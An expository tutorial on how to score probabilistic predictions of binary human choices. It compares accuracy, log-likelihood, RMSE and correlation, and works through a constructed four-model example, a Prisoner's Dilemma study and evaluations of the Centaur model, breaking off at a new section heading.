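# Scoring probabilistic predictions of binary choices: accuracy, log-likelihood, RMSE and correlation

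## The prediction problem, the four scores and two examples

A probabilistic prediction of a binary choice is the probability that a person will take a particular one of two options. Models in psychology, economics and computer science make such predictions, for instance about whether a player in an experiment will cooperate with a partner or whether a gambler will take the riskier bet. Researchers evaluate the predictions by comparing them with the choices people made. Four common scores for doing this are accuracy, log-likelihood, root mean squared error (RMSE) and correlation.

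### Forecasts, single choices and calibration

The forecast, p, is the probability a model gives to option 1 before anyone knows the choice. The outcome, y, is 1 if the person takes option 1 and 0 if the person takes option 2. One number is enough for the forecast because the probability of option 2 must be 1 − p. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call the binary case the simplest and most popular form of probabilistic forecasting. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) contains a typical model. After each round of a two-player game, the model takes in both players' moves and the reward, updates an internal state, and returns a probability for each move the player might make next.

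A single choice provides very little evidence about whether such a probability was right. If the forecast is 0.7 and the person takes option 2, the forecast could still be right, since a true probability of 0.7 produces that choice three times in ten. The choice is also consistent with many other values of p. Only a forecast of exactly 0 or exactly 1 can be refuted by one choice. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) makes the general point that each forecast can be compared with only one observation, but a collection of forecasts can be assessed as a whole. If 100 people choose independently, each with a true probability of 0.7 of taking option 1, the number who take it will be between about 61 and 79 nineteen times in twenty. A count of 50 would therefore be strong evidence against the forecast, though it would not show which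 particular choices the model got wrong.

Such a collection can show whether a model has good *calibration*, the agreement between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Among all the choices for which a calibrated model gives option 1 a probability of 0.7, 70 per cent go to option 1, and the same holds for any other value the model uses. In symbols, P(y = 1 | p) = p. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) traces the idea to meteorology, where it was used to evaluate forecasts of events such as rain. Statisticians have since proposed many more definitions, but *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that many of them coincide when the outcome is binary, so most of that literature isn't needed for scoring yes-or-no choices.

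One weaker notion, which Resin and colleagues call marginal calibration, remains distinct and is easy to mistake for calibration itself. It requires only that the average forecast equal the overall frequency. For example, a model might give option 1 a probability of 0.9 in half of the choices and 0.1 in the rest, while people take option 1 half of the time in both sets. The average forecast of 0.5 matches the overall frequency, but each forecast is 0.4 away from the frequency in its set.

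Full calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces 0.3 every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. These forecasts lack *sharpness*, the concentration of the forecasts, which for a binary choice means how close they are to 0 or 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the goal of probabilistic forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

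### Why the data must be new to the model

Most models have adjustable parameters, which researchers usually set to the values that make a sample of known choices most probable. A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in that sample, and its score on the same choices will then overstate how well it predicts new ones. Scoring the model on *held-out data*, choices not used in the fitting, avoids this problem.

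*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) fits a model of human memory and learning to about seven million choices from 137 experiments. The model reads each experiment as text, which the paper encodes in two ways: as phonemes, the sound units of speech, and as the word fragments that language models normally use. The word-fragment version has about 1.75 million parameters in its encoding layer, compared with about 11,000 for the phoneme version. It did better on the training data, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,904,051 against 3,066,566 (lower is better). On held-out sessions the phoneme version did better by 7,014 points, so choosing by the training data alone would have meant picking the wrong model.

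Data set aside for testing can't be used to fit the model, so researchers often use *cross-validation*. They split the data repeatedly into a training set and a test set, refit the model each time, and average its performance over the tests. The choice of test set determines what the score is evidence for. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) predicted cooperation rates in repeated games from simulations of a simple learning model. Every method they tried did less well at predicting treatments unlike those used to fit the parameters than at predicting unseen sessions. A model can therefore predict new people's behavior well in familiar conditions and still do poorly in new conditions, so a paper that reports "out-of-sample" performance should say which of these it tested.

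### The four scores

*Accuracy* is the share of choices the model predicted correctly, where a forecast above 0.5 counts as predicting option 1 and a forecast below 0.5 counts as predicting option 2. The *log-likelihood* is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made. If p is the predicted probability of option 1, the model gave probability p to a choice of option 1 and 1 − p to a choice of option 2. *RMSE* is the square root of the mean squared difference between what the model predicted and what happened. *Correlation* is Pearson's r between predicted and observed choice rates. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the two sets of rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

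Accuracy and log-likelihood apply to single choices. Correlation, as used here, applies to averages, such as the share of people who took option 1 in each period or in each *group* (a set of choices that people made under the same conditions). RMSE can apply to either. On single choices, it compares p with an outcome of 0 or 1, and its square is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. On averages, it compares a predicted rate with an observed one. These two versions measure different things, so a published RMSE is hard to interpret unless you know what, if anything, the author averaged first.

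Sign conventions also cause confusion. A log-likelihood for binary choices is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Many authors, including Binz and Schulz, reverse the sign, so that lower values are better. Theoretical papers differ too. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward, whereas Waghmare and Ziegel treat it as a penalty and note that most of the newer work does the same.

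Scores also differ in whether they reward honest forecasts. Under a *strictly proper* score, a forecaster who knows the true probability of each choice gets the best expected score only by reporting it. Under a score that is merely *proper*, reporting the true probability still gets the best expected score, but other forecasts may tie with it. An *improper* score can give a better expected score for reporting something else. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier, writing in 1950, as the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. The squared error he proposed is now called the Brier score.

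A worked case shows how much hangs on the choice of rule. Let the true probability of option 1 be 0.7. Then a forecast of p meets the outcome 1 with probability 0.7 and the outcome 0 with probability 0.3, and its expected squared error is

$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = (p-0.7)^2 + 0.21.$$

The first term on the right is zero only at the true probability, p = 0.7, so the expected squared error is smallest there, at 0.21. A forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.30.

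Now replace the square with the plain distance between forecast and outcome. The expected absolute error is

$$0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p,$$

which falls steadily as p rises. The honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, and the smallest possible value, 0.30, belongs to a forecast of 1. A modeller who tuned a model to minimise absolute error would thus push it towards a certainty that the facts do not support. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give the general result: under absolute error the best forecast of a binary event is 1 when the true probability is above one half and 0 when it is below. This is awkward, since mean absolute error looks like the more natural of the two measures and is easier to explain.

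The Brier score and the log-likelihood are strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery set out, while accuracy is only proper. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both have an expected accuracy of 70 per cent, the same as the honest forecast. The classification does not apply to correlation, which is calculated from a whole series of rates and does not score each forecast separately.

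### A constructed example

With a small invented data set, we can compute everything by hand. In each of four periods, 100 people choose between option 1 and option 2. The number who choose option 1 falls from 95 in the first period to 40 in the last, and option 1 receives 265 of the 400 choices. Four models, none fitted to these choices, each give one forecast per period, which applies to all 100 people in that period.

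| Period | People taking option 1, of 100 | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Model A's predictions follow the decline in the observed rate from period to period but are 0.30 too low throughout. Model B's predictions miss the observed rate by 0.05 to 0.15 in every period and are never close to 0 or 1. In every period, Model C gives a probability close to 1 to the option that most people chose. Model D predicts the rate exactly in the second and fourth periods and comes close in the first, but in the first period it gives option 1 a probability of 1.00 even though five people chose option 2. With these figures, a different model comes first on each of the four scores.

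### Predicting cooperation in thirty games

The other example is a real comparison of models. In *Predicting Human Cooperation*, Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) pooled 168,386 choices from published experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and used all four scores to test five models on them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R, and if both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S (for example, 5, 3, 1 and 0), so defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both players are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated game, the same two players play for multiple periods and can respond to each other's earlier choices.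 Cooperation is option 1 here, so a forecast is a probability of cooperating.

The experiments covered thirty *game structures*, each a particular set of payoffs and rules. Some had a fixed number of periods, and in others the interaction ended after each period with a set probability. Some had random payoffs, and some occasionally reversed a player's move at random. Interactions lasted five periods on average and thirty-eight at most. Cooperation rates ranged from 10 to 78 per cent across structures. Players made 32,614 choices in the first period of an interaction, when they had only the rules of the game to go on, and 135,772 in later periods, when they could react to earlier moves.

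Nay and Vorobeychik fitted a model on twenty-nine game structures, predicted the choices in the thirtieth, and repeated this thirty times so that each structure served once as the test. This is leave-one-out cross-validation with the structure as the unit, and it tests whether a model can predict play under rules it was not fitted on. The number of test cases is thirty if we count structures and 168,386 if we count individual choices.

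Their main model, the *full* model, has two parts, both logistic regressions. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. The first part, which they call static, forecasts the opening move from the game structure alone: two indices computed from the payoffs, the expected length of the interaction, and indicators for features such as random payoffs. The second, dynamic part forecasts every later move. It uses the description of the game plus both players' moves in the previous period and the number of the current period.

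Two of the competitors are this model with a part removed. The *static-only* model uses the first regression in all periods and so ignores everything the players do. The *dynamic-only* model uses the second regression in all periods. Since the first period has no previous moves, Nay and Vorobeychik generated them at random, with cooperation and defection equally likely.

A competing model, *fEWA* (functional experience-weighted attraction learning), comes from behavioural game theory and has been described as state-of-the-art. It assigns each of the two actions a numerical attraction. After every period, it discounts the old attractions and adds the payoffs, counting in full what the chosen action earned and in part what the other action would have earned. A logistic function then converts the attractions into the probability of cooperating in the next period. The model can account for a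 game's payoffs but not its other rules.

Last comes a constant *baseline*, which gives every choice the same forecast, the observed average level of cooperation.

Nay and Vorobeychik computed accuracy and log-likelihood for all five models on single choices, giving the models the players' real previous moves. For RMSE and correlation, they had the models simulate each game from its rules alone and compared the simulated cooperation rates with the observed ones, both for each of the thirty structures as a whole and for 212 separate periods within them.

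## Deciding what the model may see: the next choice or the whole run

Before computing any score, an evaluator has to decide what information to give the model for each forecast. This matters whenever people choose repeatedly, because their earlier choices are often the best guide to the next one. In a *next-choice forecast*, the model gets the person's real earlier choices, while in a *whole-run forecast* it gets only the rules of the task and continues from its own simulated choices. Psychologists refer to a model's performance on these as predictive and generative, respectively. A model can do well at one and badly at the other with the same parameters.

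### The two procedures

In both settings, the researcher first fits the model to training data and then fixes its parameters. Next-choice forecasting goes as follows:

1. Give the model the rules of the task and obtain its probability of option 1 for the first choice.
2. Record the forecast, then add the person's real choice to the history, along with whatever followed from it, such as a reward or a partner's move.
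3. Obtain the next forecast from this real history, and continue to the last choice.
4. Score each forecast against the choice the person made.

A whole-run forecast starts in the same way but makes no further use of the person's choices until the end:

1. Give the model the rules of the task and obtain its probability of option 1 for the first choice.
2. Draw a simulated choice at random with that probability.
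3. Work out what would have followed from the simulated choice, and add both to the history.
4. Obtain the next forecast from this simulated history, and continue to the last choice.
5. Repeat the run many times, and compare the share of simulated choices that went to option 1, by period or by group, with the share among real people.

If two people play each other, the researcher has to simulate both. The computer also has to draw each choice at random using the predicted probability. If it always took the more probable option, a forecast of 0.7 would become a certainty, and the simulated players would be far more consistent than the model implies. Because the draws are random, a small number of runs gives only a rough answer. With 32 runs and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error of the simulated rate in any one period is √(0.25/32), or about 0.09.

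Errors accumulate only in whole runs. Suppose that people who took option 1 last time take it again with probability 0.9, while people who took option 2 last time change to option 1 with probability 0.1. If $m_t$ is the share of people taking option 1 in period t, then

$$m_{t+1} = 0.9m_t + 0.1(1-m_t) = 0.1 + 0.8m_t.$$

Suppose a model has this rule exactly right, but its forecast for the first period is 0.20 too low. If it is given the real history before each later forecast, it makes no further errors. If it has to predict the whole run from its own forecasts, 80% of each period's error carries into the next, so the predicted rate is too low by 0.16 in the second period, 0.13 in the third and 0.08 in the fifth.

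A small error in the rule itself can do more harm because it recurs every period. If every forecast is 0.02 too high for the history it starts from, next-choice forecasts stay 0.02 too high. In a whole run, each period carries over 0.8 of the existing error and adds another 0.02, so the total rises towards 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10, five times the original error. If people's choices did not depend on their earlier ones, the factor would be 0 instead of 0.8, and the two procedures would give the same forecasts.

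### A model that predicts well and never adapts

In a *reversal task*, a person chooses repeatedly between two options, and partway through the better option becomes the worse one. For example, option 1 might pay a reward 80 per cent of the time and option 2 only 20 per cent of the time for the first 50 trials, with the two rates swapped for the last 50. Nobody tells the person about the swap. People typically keep choosing option 1 for several trials after the swap, then switch to option 2.

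The *repetition model* ignores rewards. It repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability and otherwise picks the other option. Suppose a person settles on option 1, switches to option 2 a few trials after the swap, and on four other occasions tries the less favoured option once before going back. That makes nine switches and 90 repeats in the 99 choices after the first. The best-fitting probability of repeating is 90/99, or about 0.91, and the model predicts 91 per cent of these choices correctly. The lasting switch to option 2, which the task is designed to study, accounts for only one of the model's nine errors.

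When the model runs alone and makes its first choice at random, it stays with an option for 11 choices on average and then switches, whether or not that option has been rewarded. Over many runs, the share of runs choosing option 1 is 0.5 on every trial, before and after the swap. If every run starts on option 1, as the person did, the share falls from 1 to about 0.57 by the eleventh trial and levels off at 0.5, whereas a group of real people would go from mostly choosing option 1 to mostly choosing option 2.

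Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that researchers should not choose models by fit alone. They simulated a learner's choices on a shorter reversal task, with the swap after 15 trials, and fitted two models to them. These were the repetition model and *win–stay/lose–switch*, which tends to repeat a rewarded choice and to switch after an unrewarded one. The repetition model had the higher likelihood, but when they simulated both models with the best-fitting parameters, it could not follow the reversal at all. They compare the repetition model to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is right more often than chance but useless for simulating how the weather develops.

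Palminteri and his co-authors argue that comparing likelihoods only ranks the candidate models, all of which may be bad. Simulation can rule a model out altogether. The researcher picks the behavioural effect that the model is supposed to explain, simulates the model, and rejects it if the effect fails to appear and the simulated data differ significantly from the real data. That rejection holds whatever other models anyone proposes later. Passing is weaker evidence, since the model may still fail on some other effect. They surveyed about 300 studies published since 2009 in six leading journals and found that up to 82 per cent of those with computational models contained no simulations.

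The likelihood is still useful because it can show that a model is missing something. In a second example from the same paper, a model that bases each choice on a weighted average of recent choices predicts next choices better than a standard learning model, even though only the learning model tracks the reversal accurately. The learning model predicts less well because successive choices depend on one another more strongly in the data than in the model. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, draw a similar lesson from the first example. They would discard the repetition model, but they take its better fit as a warning that win–stay/lose–switch is also missing something important, and suggest looking for a model that combines the two.

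A simulated model can also fail by performing too well. Wilson and Collins simulated an agent that had to learn which of three actions to take for each of three stimuli but was blind to the stimuli. They then fitted a model that uses the stimuli. The model gave the blind agent's choices a higher average likelihood than the choices of an agent that learned the way the model does, because the blind agent chose less randomly. But when the model made its own choices, using the parameters fitted to the blind agent, it learned the task much better than the agent had. Wilson and Collins add that there is no rule of thumb for when a simulation is close enough, so researchers have to judge which effects matter and how large a mismatch to tolerate.

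### Centaur as a predictor and as a simulated participant

The distinction now matters in practice because some psychologists want to use language models in place of human participants when they try out new experiments. The best-known candidate is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood per response (lower is better) was 0.44 on people whose choices it had not been trained on, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the particular tasks.

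Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur alone, which they describe as a much stronger test. One task was the *horizon task*, in which people make a few instructed choices between two slot machines and then a varying number of free ones. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people 52.8. A statistical test supported equivalence to within 3 points, a generous margin because it is about one standard deviation of the human scores. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In a separate learning task, its runs reproduced the range of strategies found across participants.

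In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks in both settings and reached a less favourable conclusion. They scored Centaur's next-choice forecasts by average negative log-likelihood and compared the behaviour patterns in its whole runs with those in the data.

Their first task was the 100-trial reversal task described above. Centaur predicted next choices better than Llama did, but when it ran alone its reversal was weak and varied greatly between runs. In some runs it kept choosing option 1 to the end, and in others it switched between the options seemingly at random. Llama produced a more recognisable reversal.

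Namazova and colleagues generated the choices in this test with a Rescorla–Wagner model instead of collecting them from people. This model is a simple learning rule that, with the settings they used, moves the estimated value of the chosen option halfway towards each new reward. The test therefore shows that Centaur's runs differ from those of a learning model. It is evidence against Centaur as a simulation of people only because other experiments have found that people reverse their choices within several trials of such a swap.

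The data for the horizon task came from 31 human participants. People explore more when they have six free choices than when they have one, because they have more time to use what they learn. Centaur's next-choice score was comparable to that of a learning model fitted to the task, but its own runs showed neither this horizon effect nor the human rise in the share of optimal choices over trials. The evidence on next choices is weak because the test set contained six people and, according to the method description, the learning model's score came from simulated play, while Centaur was given the participants' real choices.

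Centaur's developers reported success on the same task, but they compared total points and a parameter for exploration, whereas Namazova's team compared the share of optimal choices at each stage. The two results need not conflict, because a model can earn about as much as people do while making its good choices at different times. Anyone who reports that a model "behaves like people" in simulation therefore needs to say which features of behaviour they checked.

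The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. It has four options per trial, so the choices aren't binary, and Centaur wasn't trained on it. A model designed for the task did better than Centaur in both settings. When run alone, Centaur stuck to outdated rules and abandoned correct ones substantially more often than people did.

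Centaur's developers have since tested it further. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that Centaur predicted human responses on tasks outside its training data better than the model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Palminteri is one of the paper's many co-authors. The test again used the negative log-likelihood of individual responses, so the result strengthens the case for Centaur as a predictor of next choices but does not address the objection about whole runs.

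*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) provides more direct evidence on simulated participants. Centaur simulated 25 participants for each of fifty experiments, and theories developed from their choices could generalise to people when tested on ten held-out human experiments. This is encouraging, but the simulated participants chose between pairs of options presented in random order, which may be easier to simulate than a task where the better option changes partway through.

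A good next-choice score may reveal little about how a model arrives at its forecasts. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models information about the reward structure of a learning task, without fine-tuning them, and obtained next-choice scores comparable to Centaur's. They had to estimate each probability by sampling answers, and they warn that the comparison is not strictly like for like.

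### How a poor first period affects whole runs of cooperation

Nay and Vorobeychik used both settings: next-choice forecasts for accuracy and log-likelihood, and whole runs for RMSE and correlation. Their dynamic-only model nearly matches the full model on next choices after the first period but does less well on whole runs:

| Score | Setting | Full model | Dynamic-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
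| Accuracy, first period | Next choice | 68% | 57% |
| Accuracy, later periods | Next choice | 86% | 85% |
| RMSE, by period | Whole run | 0.149 | 0.163 |
| Correlation, by period | Whole run | 0.755 | 0.713 |

The near tie in later periods is expected, because the two models forecast those choices in the same way. They differ in the first period, where the dynamic-only model starts from invented previous moves. In next-choice forecasting, this affects only the first-period forecasts, since the model gets the players' real opening moves before it forecasts the second period. In a whole run, the model's own simulated opening moves become the history for later forecasts.

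An error in the opening forecast carries into later periods because players tend to repeat their moves. Nay and Vorobeychik found that a player's own previous move was the strongest predictor of the next one. To measure the effect of the opening, they simulated a game with average characteristics and set the first-period cooperation rate by hand. The cooperation rate in later periods was 18 per cent when nobody cooperated in the first period and 68 per cent when everybody did. If the effect is roughly linear between those extremes, an opening forecast that is 10 percentage points too low makes the later forecasts about 5 points too low. The rules of the game can offset the effect of the opening. The most favourable rules raised the later rate to 43 per cent after an opening with no cooperation, and the least favourable rules lowered it to 35 per cent after an opening with full cooperation.

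These figures come from the fitted model, so they are better evidence of how errors spread through its simulations than of how real players would respond. The dynamic-only model's disadvantage is also fairly small. In a paired test, the two models' errors differed significantly on the average cooperation rates of the thirty game structures, but not on the 212 period-by-period rates.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder provide independent evidence that the opening matters. They simulated play with a model in which the payoffs and the players' experience of earlier games affect only the first round of each new interaction, and every later move depends only on the previous round. This model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as models with more parameters.

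Nay and Vorobeychik's static-only model ignores history, so it carries no early errors forward and gives the same probabilities whether it is predicting the next choice or the whole run. It correctly predicted only 68 per cent of next choices after the first period, 18 percentage points fewer than the full model. But its whole-run RMSE on the average cooperation rate of each game structure was 0.113, compared with 0.126 for the full model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Either model could therefore be used to estimate how much people would cooperate under a new set of rules, but the full model is much better for predicting a particular player's next move.

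### Which setting to use

Next-choice forecasts are the right test when the model will have the real history at the time of use, as in a program that must respond to a player's next move. They also suit research on how people react to what has just happened, because every model being compared starts from the same events. If people tend to repeat their choices, however, a high score can be misleading, because a model can get much of it by copying the last choice.

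Whole-run forecasts are the right test for a model meant to predict an experiment nobody has run yet or to stand in for human participants. They are also necessary when a researcher claims that a model explains a pattern that unfolds over time, such as a reversal or a decline in cooperation. For such claims, Palminteri and colleagues recommend using both next-choice predictions and whole-run simulations. The researcher simulates the candidate models before the experiment to check that they predict different behaviour, then compares how well they predict the data, preferably on held-out choices, and finally simulates them again with the fitted parameters. Palminteri and colleagues make an exception for questions with no obvious behavioural effect to reproduce, such as whether people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. For these questions, predicting held-out data can be enough,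 provided the researcher has checked on simulated data that the method picks out the correct model.

All four scores can be used in either setting. A researcher can average next-choice forecasts by period and compute their RMSE against the observed rates, or use the simulated rate in each period as a forecast for single choices and compute its log-likelihood. Nay and Vorobeychik changed the setting and the scores together, so when two of their models rank in one order on accuracy and the opposite order on RMSE, either change could be the reason.

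## Accuracy: counting correct calls

Accuracy depends only on a model's *call*, its prediction of which option the person will take, and not on how confident the model was.

### The calculation

1. If the forecast is above 0.5, call option 1. If it is below 0.5, call option 2.
2. Give a call one point if it matches the choice and nothing if it doesn't.
3. If the forecast is exactly 0.5, give it half a point whatever the person chose.
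4. Add up the points and divide by the number of choices.

In the constructed example, each model makes the same call for all 100 people in a period. Model A's forecast of 0.65 in the first period is a call of option 1, which 95 people took. Its other three forecasts are calls of option 2, which 30, 40 and 60 people took in those periods. That makes 225 correct calls out of 400. The correct calls for all four models are:

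| Period | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total of 400 | 225 | 265 | 285 | 265 |
| Accuracy | 0.5625 | 0.6625 | 0.7125 | 0.6625 |

Model C has the highest accuracy because its call matches the majority choice in every period, and no model that makes one call per period could do better. Models B and D tie, with the same accuracy as calling option 1 every time.

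The half point in step 3 is a convention, and authors differ on it. Gneiting and Raftery split the credit this way, while Brehmer and Gneiting treat a forecast of exactly 0.5 as a call of option 1. Nay and Vorobeychik count a call as correct if the forecast was above 0.5 and the player cooperated, or below 0.5 and the player defected. Taken literally, their rule always counts a forecast of exactly 0.5 as wrong.

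The rule for ties rarely matters for a logistic regression, which almost never returns exactly 0.5. It can matter a lot for a learning model that starts with no preference between the options and so gives 0.5 for every person's first choice. In the extreme case, a model that forecasts 0.5 for all 400 choices in the constructed example has an accuracy of 0.5 with half points, 0.6625 if ties count as calls of option 1, and zero under the literal reading of Nay and Vorobeychik's definition. Half points have the advantage that the result doesn't depend on which option the researcher labeled 1.

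### What the cut at 0.5 discards

Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same call, so they count equally toward accuracy. If Model B's first-period forecast rose from 0.80 to 0.95, exactly the observed rate, its accuracy would not change.

A much smaller change in a forecast has a large effect on accuracy if it crosses the 0.5 cut. Models B and D both forecast 0.49 in the third period, when 60 people took option 1. If either model had forecast 0.51 instead, it would have gained 60 correct calls and lost 40. Its accuracy would have risen from 0.6625 to 0.7125, tying with Model C, which now wins outright. When many people share a forecast, as they do whenever a model predicts from the rules of a game alone, it is worth checking how many forecasts lie close to 0.5 before interpreting an accuracy gap of five percentage points.

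Because of these jumps, a model that leaves out an important predictor can have higher accuracy than one that includes it. The biostatistician Frank Harrell gives an example in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017). He simulated 400 people with a yes-or-no outcome whose true probability depended strongly on both age and sex, then fitted logistic regressions with age alone, sex alone, both, and neither. A likelihood-based test showed that both predictors mattered, but the model with the highest accuracy left out sex.

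The simulation's formula may explain this. In it, being male raises the probability as much as being about 19 years older. Adding sex to a model that already has age therefore changes the call only for people in a middle band of ages, whose true probabilities are fairly close to 0.5. Calls about these people are nearly coin tosses, so a few chance outcomes can outweigh a real improvement in the forecasts. A single simulated sample shows that this can happen, but not how often.

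### Why accuracy is proper but not strictly proper

Let q be the true probability of option 1. With half points for ties, the expected accuracy of a forecast p is

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } p > 0.5,\\ 0.5 & \text{if } p = 0.5,\\ 1-q & \text{if } p < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The best expected score is the larger of q and 1 − q. Reporting the true probability, p = q, always achieves this because it is on the correct side of 0.5, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because the score depends only on which side of 0.5 p is on, and every other forecast on the correct side does equally well. If q is exactly 0.5, all forecasts have the same expected score.

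Brehmer and Gneiting reach the same score by starting from absolute error, which is improper because it rewards exaggeration. If the evaluator rounds every forecast to 0 or 1 before computing the error, the error is 0 for a correct call and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is then the share of wrong calls, or one minus the accuracy. Exaggerating a forecast no longer changes its score, because the evaluator rounds it to the same value either way.

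Some critics go further and call accuracy improper. Harrell's post *damage caused by classification* (2017) originally did so, and Brehmer and Gneiting cite it when they correct the claim. The current text describes accuracy as "not a strictly proper scoring rule", although the title still includes the word "improper". The disagreement was more about terminology than practice, since Brehmer and Gneiting also think accuracy has serious limitations and call Harrell's case for this persuasive.

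Fitting or choosing a model by an improper score pushes its forecasts away from the true probabilities. Accuracy merely fails to pull them closer, so a model tuned for accuracy alone may end up with good probabilities or very bad ones. Model C, for example, gives option 1 a probability of 0.99 in a period when 60 per cent of people take it, yet it ranks first on accuracy.

### When a correct call is what matters

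Accuracy is the right score when someone has to act on the call and both kinds of error are equally bad. For example, a food-ordering app might preselect delivery or collection for each customer, who can correct either mistake with one tap. Forecasting a 0.51 or a 0.99 probability of delivery leads to the same preselection and the same result, so the app's designers want the model with the most correct calls, even if its probabilities are poor.

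If the costs differ, the cut should move. Let c be the cost of wrongly calling option 1 and 1 − c the cost of wrongly calling option 2, in units that make the two add up to 1. If the forecast p is right, calling option 1 has an expected cost of c(1 − p), and calling option 2 has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. Option 1 is the cheaper call when

$$c(1-p) < (1-c)p, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > c.$$

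*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives this result for any calibrated model. When the two kinds of error are equally bad, c is one half and the cutoff returns to 0.5.

Suppose that wrongly calling option 1 costs three times as much as wrongly calling option 2, so that c = 0.75. In the second period of the constructed example, 70 of the 100 people take option 1. Calling option 1 for everyone produces 30 errors at a cost of 3 each, for a total of 90. Calling option 2 for everyone produces 70 errors at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 70. Calling option 2 is therefore cheaper, even though it is wrong more often. Model D's forecast of 0.70 and Model B's 0.62 are below c and lead to this cheaper call, while Model C's 0.99 is above c and leads to the call that costs 20 more. Accuracy ignores the difference between 0.70 and 0.99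 because it counts both as calls for option 1.

If the evaluator moves the cut but still counts every match equally, accuracy can reward exaggeration. Suppose the cut is 0.75 and the true probability of option 1 is 0.70. An honest forecast becomes a call of option 2, which is right 30 per cent of the time. Exaggerating to 0.80 gives a call of option 1, which is right 70 per cent of the time. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that accuracy is improper at clinically relevant cuts other than 0.5 or the overall frequency of the outcome. In this example, the evaluator can fix the problem by adding up the losses from the errors instead of counting the errors.

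Flores and colleagues argue that real decisions seldom meet the condition that both kinds of error are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, for instance, a court that chose its model by accuracy would treat a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. Their objection is weaker for most research on human choice, where nobody acts on the calls and there are no harms to compare. But accuracy then also loses its best justification, because no decision depends only on the call.

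### Averaging over choices or over groups

When the data come in groups, such as different experiments or games, there are two ways to calculate an overall accuracy. The evaluator can divide all the correct calls by all the choices, which gives large groups more weight. Or the evaluator can calculate the accuracy within each group and take the plain average, so that every group counts equally. Here is a case with one group of 900 choices and one of 100:

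| | Accuracy, 900 choices | Accuracy, 100 choices | Average over choices | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| Model Y | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model X makes 810 correct calls in the large group and 50 in the small one, a total of 860 out of 1,000. It wins by six points if we average over choices but loses by ten if we average over groups. The two averages agree in the constructed example because every period has 100 choices.

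Averaging over choices suits a model that will face the same mix of conditions again. Averaging over groups is better for judging how a model will do under new conditions, because one very large experiment can't dominate the result. But small groups give noisy estimates and still get the same weight as large ones. The standard error of Model X's accuracy is about 5 percentage points in the small group and 1 point in the large one, if the choices are independent.

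Nay and Vorobeychik's figure of 86 per cent for their full model is the mean of thirty accuracies, one for each game structure. Averaging over structures fits their aim of predicting play in games that nobody has run yet. The share of the 135,772 later choices that the model called correctly could be higher or lower than 86 per cent, depending on how the model did in the structures with the most data.

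They also describe the 86 per cent as the model's overall accuracy in predicting a player's next action, but that figure excludes the first period, where accuracy is 68 per cent. Weighting the two figures by the number of choices in each part of the data gives about 83 per cent, which is a rough estimate because both figures are averages over structures. The gap between 68 and 86 per cent does not show that the model's first part is worse than its second, because opening moves may be harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for the same set of forecasting situations.

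### How common accuracy is, and the case for it

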